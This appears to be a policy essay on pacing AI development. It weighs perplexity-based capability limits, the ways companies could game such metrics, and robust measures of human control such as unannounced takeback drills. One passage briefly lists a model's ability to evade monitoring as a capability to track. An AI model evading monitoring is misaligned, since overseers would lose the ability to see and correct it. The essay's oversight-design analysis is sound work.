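*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before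 passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman supported perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It is also hard to compare a model with people using perplexity. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models.

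Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is an excellent tool for research and forecasting. However, it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

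Companies could also change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone, though meant to make AI safer, would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

A legal minimum for the human share would invite similar responses. Suppose the law required people to make at least half of a company's decisions. In one company, AI systems make 1,000 decisions a month and people make 200, so the human share is 17%. The company could split each human decision into five smaller ones. People would then make 1,000 of 2,000 decisions, and the company would comply without anyone having gained control. If the law instead required human ownership, companies could comply while handing their decisions to AI.

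Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of compute a limit on AI development should cover. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that would still work if companies relabelled their activities to avoid the limit. They also thought it better to count some harmless work by mistake than to miss work that speeds up AI progress.

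The same preference would suit a measure of human influence. A regulator could credit a delegated decision to people only if a recent, unannounced drill had shown that they could take it back. Some companies would get less credit than they deserved, but they could fix this only by passing a drill, since relabelling decisions would not raise their score.

Using several measures makes manipulation harder, but how much harder depends on how the regulator combines them. Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside pretraining loss. For human influence, suppose a company has human shares of 90%, 20% and 20% on three measures, and one of the two low shares is easy to inflate while the other is hard to fake. If the regulator averages the shares, inflating the easy one to 100% raises the result from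 43% to 70%. The result would stay at 20% if the regulator used the lowest share instead, until the company also raised the one that is hard to fake.
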